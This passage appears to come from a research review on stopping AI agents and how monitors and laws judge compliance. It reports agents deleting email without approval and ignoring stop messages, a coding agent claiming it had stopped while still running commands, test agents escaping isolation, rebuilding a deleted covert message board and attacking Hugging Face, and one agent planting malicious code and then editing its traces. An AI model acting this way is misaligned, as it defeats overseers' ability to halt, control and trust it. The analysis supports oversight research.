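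Pausing for approval had a similar gap. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, another action running in parallel could take effect during the pause. With live models choosing the actions, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan's remedy is a separate program that must allow each effect before it happens. It blocked all the violations found in the tests, provided that no effect could bypass it. Ferrando's proof about held operations depends on the same condition.

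Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets a weaker requirement in a checklist for programs that run agents. Its core clause on stopping forbids starting any new tool run or model request after a stop, but lets a tool call already under way finish. Khan's rule does not allow this if the call still has an effect to deliver. Joshi's own program passed scripted tests of the core clause but failed the checklist's wider item on stopping.

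## Stop orders in deployed systems and in law

When a deployed agent ignores an order to stop, outsiders rarely have the complete record that a controlled test provides. They usually have to reconstruct what happened from messages, screenshots and press reports.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it instructions by chat from her phone. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it started deleting email without her approval.

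Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts with a description of her screenshot. The description gives times for her messages but not for the agent's commands.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Earlier | Yue gives the instruction to wait for her approval |
| Earlier | The program condenses the conversation and loses the instruction |
| 6:00 PM | Yue asks what the agent is doing |
| 6:01 PM | First stop message: "Do not do that" |
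| 6:02 PM | Second stop message: "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 PM | Third stop message: "STOP OPENCLAW" |
| Not given | The agent runs commands to find and delete old email, and continues after the stop messages |
| Not given | Yue ends the processes on the Mac mini by hand |

All of this comes from Yue. The screenshot supports the messages and the commands, but she is the only source for the lost instruction and the way the run ended. Press reports, including Ahmed's (2026) Fortune article *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, rely on the same posts. PC Gamer raised the possibility that the story is not real.

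The lost instruction and the ignored stop messages are separate failures. The instruction was a precondition, "no deletion before an approval", and the agent broke it with its first deletion. Yue attributes the loss to compaction, in which the program compresses older parts of the conversation and data, losing detail, when the text exceeds what the model can take in at once. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, unlike the small one she had used for testing. A monitor outside the model would have retained the rule, and could have blocked the first deletion if the program had let it hold commands.

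Yue sent the stop messages while the agent was deleting, so compaction doesn't explain why it ignored them. More likely, the program did not recognise them. OpenClaw aborts a run when the user sends certain exact phrases, without leaving the decision to the model. PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue saying that the word "stop" would have worked, and notes that she never sent it on its own. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026). The version number suggests it was released the day after Yue's post, though the release notes do not mention her. Earlier versions presumably passed these phrases to the model as ordinary text. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages as stop phrases.

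The halting rule therefore depends on what counts as a signal. Yue sent three signals if any message that a person would read as an order to stop counts, but she may have sent none if only a phrase that the program recognises counts. In that case, a monitor that used the program's abort event as its signal would have reported no violation while the agent emptied the inbox.

### Verdicts on the OpenClaw run

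The next table counts all three messages as signals and starts the clock when Yue sent them.

| Rule after a stop message | Verdict on the published trace |
|---|---|
| Exit eventually | True when Yue ends the processes, if exit is final; otherwise inconclusive |
| Exit within 30 seconds | False |
| No further command | False, at the first command after a stop message |
| No command after 30 seconds | Inconclusive, because the commands have no published times |

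Finding a violation of the 30-second exit rule depends on the first message. Yue sent it before 6:02 and was still sending messages at 6:03, so if she went to the Mac mini only after the last one, the process ran for more than a minute after the first. The second message alone would not prove a violation, because she could have sent it just before 6:03 and the third a moment later. That would leave almost 30 seconds to reach the Mac mini and end the processes, which is unlikely but possible because the times are rounded to the minute.

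The unbounded exit rule gives the most favourable verdict on a run that its user considered a failure. The rule requires an exit but doesn't specify who must cause it, so Yue's intervention satisfies the rule.

The record would be even weaker evidence if the rule counted time from when the model received the stop message. By default, OpenClaw now passes a message that arrives during a run to the model at the next "model boundary", the point at which the program calls the model. If the February version did the same, a long-running deletion command could have delayed the stop messages. The screenshot does not show when the model received them, so a monitor for this rule could not return "false" from this record.

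### Stopping the model and stopping its effects

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a related fault in the forum thread *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*. While the agent was troubleshooting a container, the user told it in the chat to stop, then pressed the stop and cancel buttons, but it kept restarting things in the terminal. According to a reply in the thread, the agent then wrote that it had stopped and was waiting for an instruction, but immediately began a new task and ran more commands.

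The reply calls this a critical bug and suggests closing the terminal by hand, which acts on the commands rather than the model. The user did not see the fault again after an update, but a later post reports it in a newer version. No one in the thread identifies the cause, so it is unclear whether the model kept requesting commands or the program kept running them without the model.

For a monitor, the button press, the agent's statement and the last command are three different events. A monitor that treated the statement as a final exit would return "true" while the agent was still working. If it also had the fourth verdict, "out of model", it would switch to that verdict at the next command.

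According to OpenClaw's documentation, a stop phrase aborts the agent's run, but the user then has to ask the agent to run another command to end any background process it has started. A monitor therefore needs an exit event for each background process, as well as for the run, to establish that everything has stopped.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out that someone who controls the program around the model can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model writes. This works only if that person knows which program to stop and can reach every route the agent uses.

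### What observers noticed, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Perez recounts that the agents found a way to communicate and that 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

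Hugging Face had evidence of the effects but could not send the agents a stop order, while OpenAI could send one but did not yet know that its agents were responsible. A halting rule applies only once someone has sent a stop order. Until then, it offers no protection, and an agent can run indefinitely without violating it.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports OpenAI researchers' account that the agents had used an internal software tool as a message board for weeks. OpenAI deleted the board, rebuilt the system and revoked credentials, but the agents then re-created the board by another method. The silence after the deletion did not prove that the agents had stopped communicating for good, and no finite silence could have, as the impossibility result for "eventually stops for good" implies.

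The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered unauthorised actions in one of its own tests through unusual network traffic. It had deliberately given the agents internet access but had no monitor built to follow the test as it ran. It identified 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American does not report how long after the first of these actions AISI discovered the problem.

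Because the agents were allowed online, traffic alone probably could not show which actions were out of scope. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. An agent that edits its own traces removes the most informative events first, so detection rates measured when events are lost at random, as in Kushwaha and colleagues' simulations, may be far too optimistic for such agents. A copy of the record that the agent cannot change would avoid this problem.

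Some of the agents also left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Confirming that the first agent had exited would not have removed them.

### How often stop orders fail

Case reports do not show how often agents ignore stop orders. Agents that obey them rarely make the news, unnoticed failures go unreported, and nobody counts the stop orders people give. Press attention also affects which failures enter the record. *Incident 1542* (2026), the AI Incident Database's entry on Yue's inbox, cites a single press report, and editors created it almost four months after the event.

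Perez used that database for a broader count. Two language models from different companies independently classified about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, of which he kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. That figure includes incidents in which nobody gave an order or had any means of stopping the system, so it doesn't measure how often systems ignored stop orders. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and mostly technical capacity in cases involving physical harm or agents.

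Perez also notes that no real-world base rates exist for resistance to shutdown. ShutdownMod's failure rates cannot serve as base rates because they come from constructed requests. An operator could calculate a rate for its own agents by logging every stop order, including those the agents obeyed.

Such a log should also cover agents that stop for the wrong person. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. This would count as compliance under any halting rule that accepted his message as a signal to stop.

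### Who has a legal duty to stop a system

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these apply to a system in operation, while the others mostly concern a service or its use. None of the AI developers' frameworks he studied provides for halting a model that is already running.

| Provision | Trigger | Who must act | Required response |
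|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | None | Provider | Build in a way to interrupt the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer has reason to consider that the system poses a risk | Deployer | Suspend the system |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | An agency's request, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The developer, provider or user who receives it | Activate emergency shutdown, unless there is good cause not to |
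| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | A serious incident | Developer and provider | Fix, suspend or recall the system, and notify the authority |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, on which the Act places special duties. Once these duties apply, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

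This clause requires a capability, not a response in any particular run. A run in which nobody presses the button provides no evidence about whether the button works. The clause does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence, and no public authority has the power to use the button. The other three rows of the table have the form of response obligations.

### Legal deadlines and proof of compliance

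The stop clause in Article 14 sets no time limit. If it is read literally as a rule about what happens after someone presses the stop button, it has the same weakness as the unbounded halting rule. A court would probably not accept an indefinite wait, but a monitor needs a specific time limit to detect a violation.

The deadline for stopping has to leave enough time to reach the "safe state". Perez notes that stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in sequence. On railways, the physics of braking determines the minimum stopping time, and regulators set speed limits and the distance between trains to allow for it. An agent's provider could measure how long the agent takes to reach a safe state, set the deadline accordingly and limit what the agent may do in the meantime.

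Under Article 79 of the Act, a national authority that finds a system non-compliant must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. An agent can finish deleting an inbox within minutes, so this deadline is too long to stop it, though it may suit a product recall.

Governments can also set deadlines case by case. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew them for all users because it could not sort users by nationality. According to the headline of an Axios article that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take one of them down. The order is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check exactly what it required. It concerned access to a service, which is easier to verify than whether an agent and all its delegated work have stopped.

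The EU AI Act supports the stop clause in Article 14 with two documents. The technical documentation must assess which oversight measures the system needs, and the instructions for use must explain those measures to the deployer. The provider writes both before deployment, so they can describe a stop procedure but cannot prove that it worked on a given day. Regular drills on test runs, with a fixed time limit, would be better evidence that the stop procedure works.

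Proving that a system obeyed a particular order would require a record of who gave the order and with what authority, when it arrived, when the last effect occurred, and when each process ended. In Yue's case, the public record contains only the wording of the orders and the minute she sent each one.

China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require a provider that discovers a major security threat to restrict or stop the service and store the records. Perez finds that none of the 40 instruments fully specifies what the people involved must preserve after a stop, or when the system may start again.
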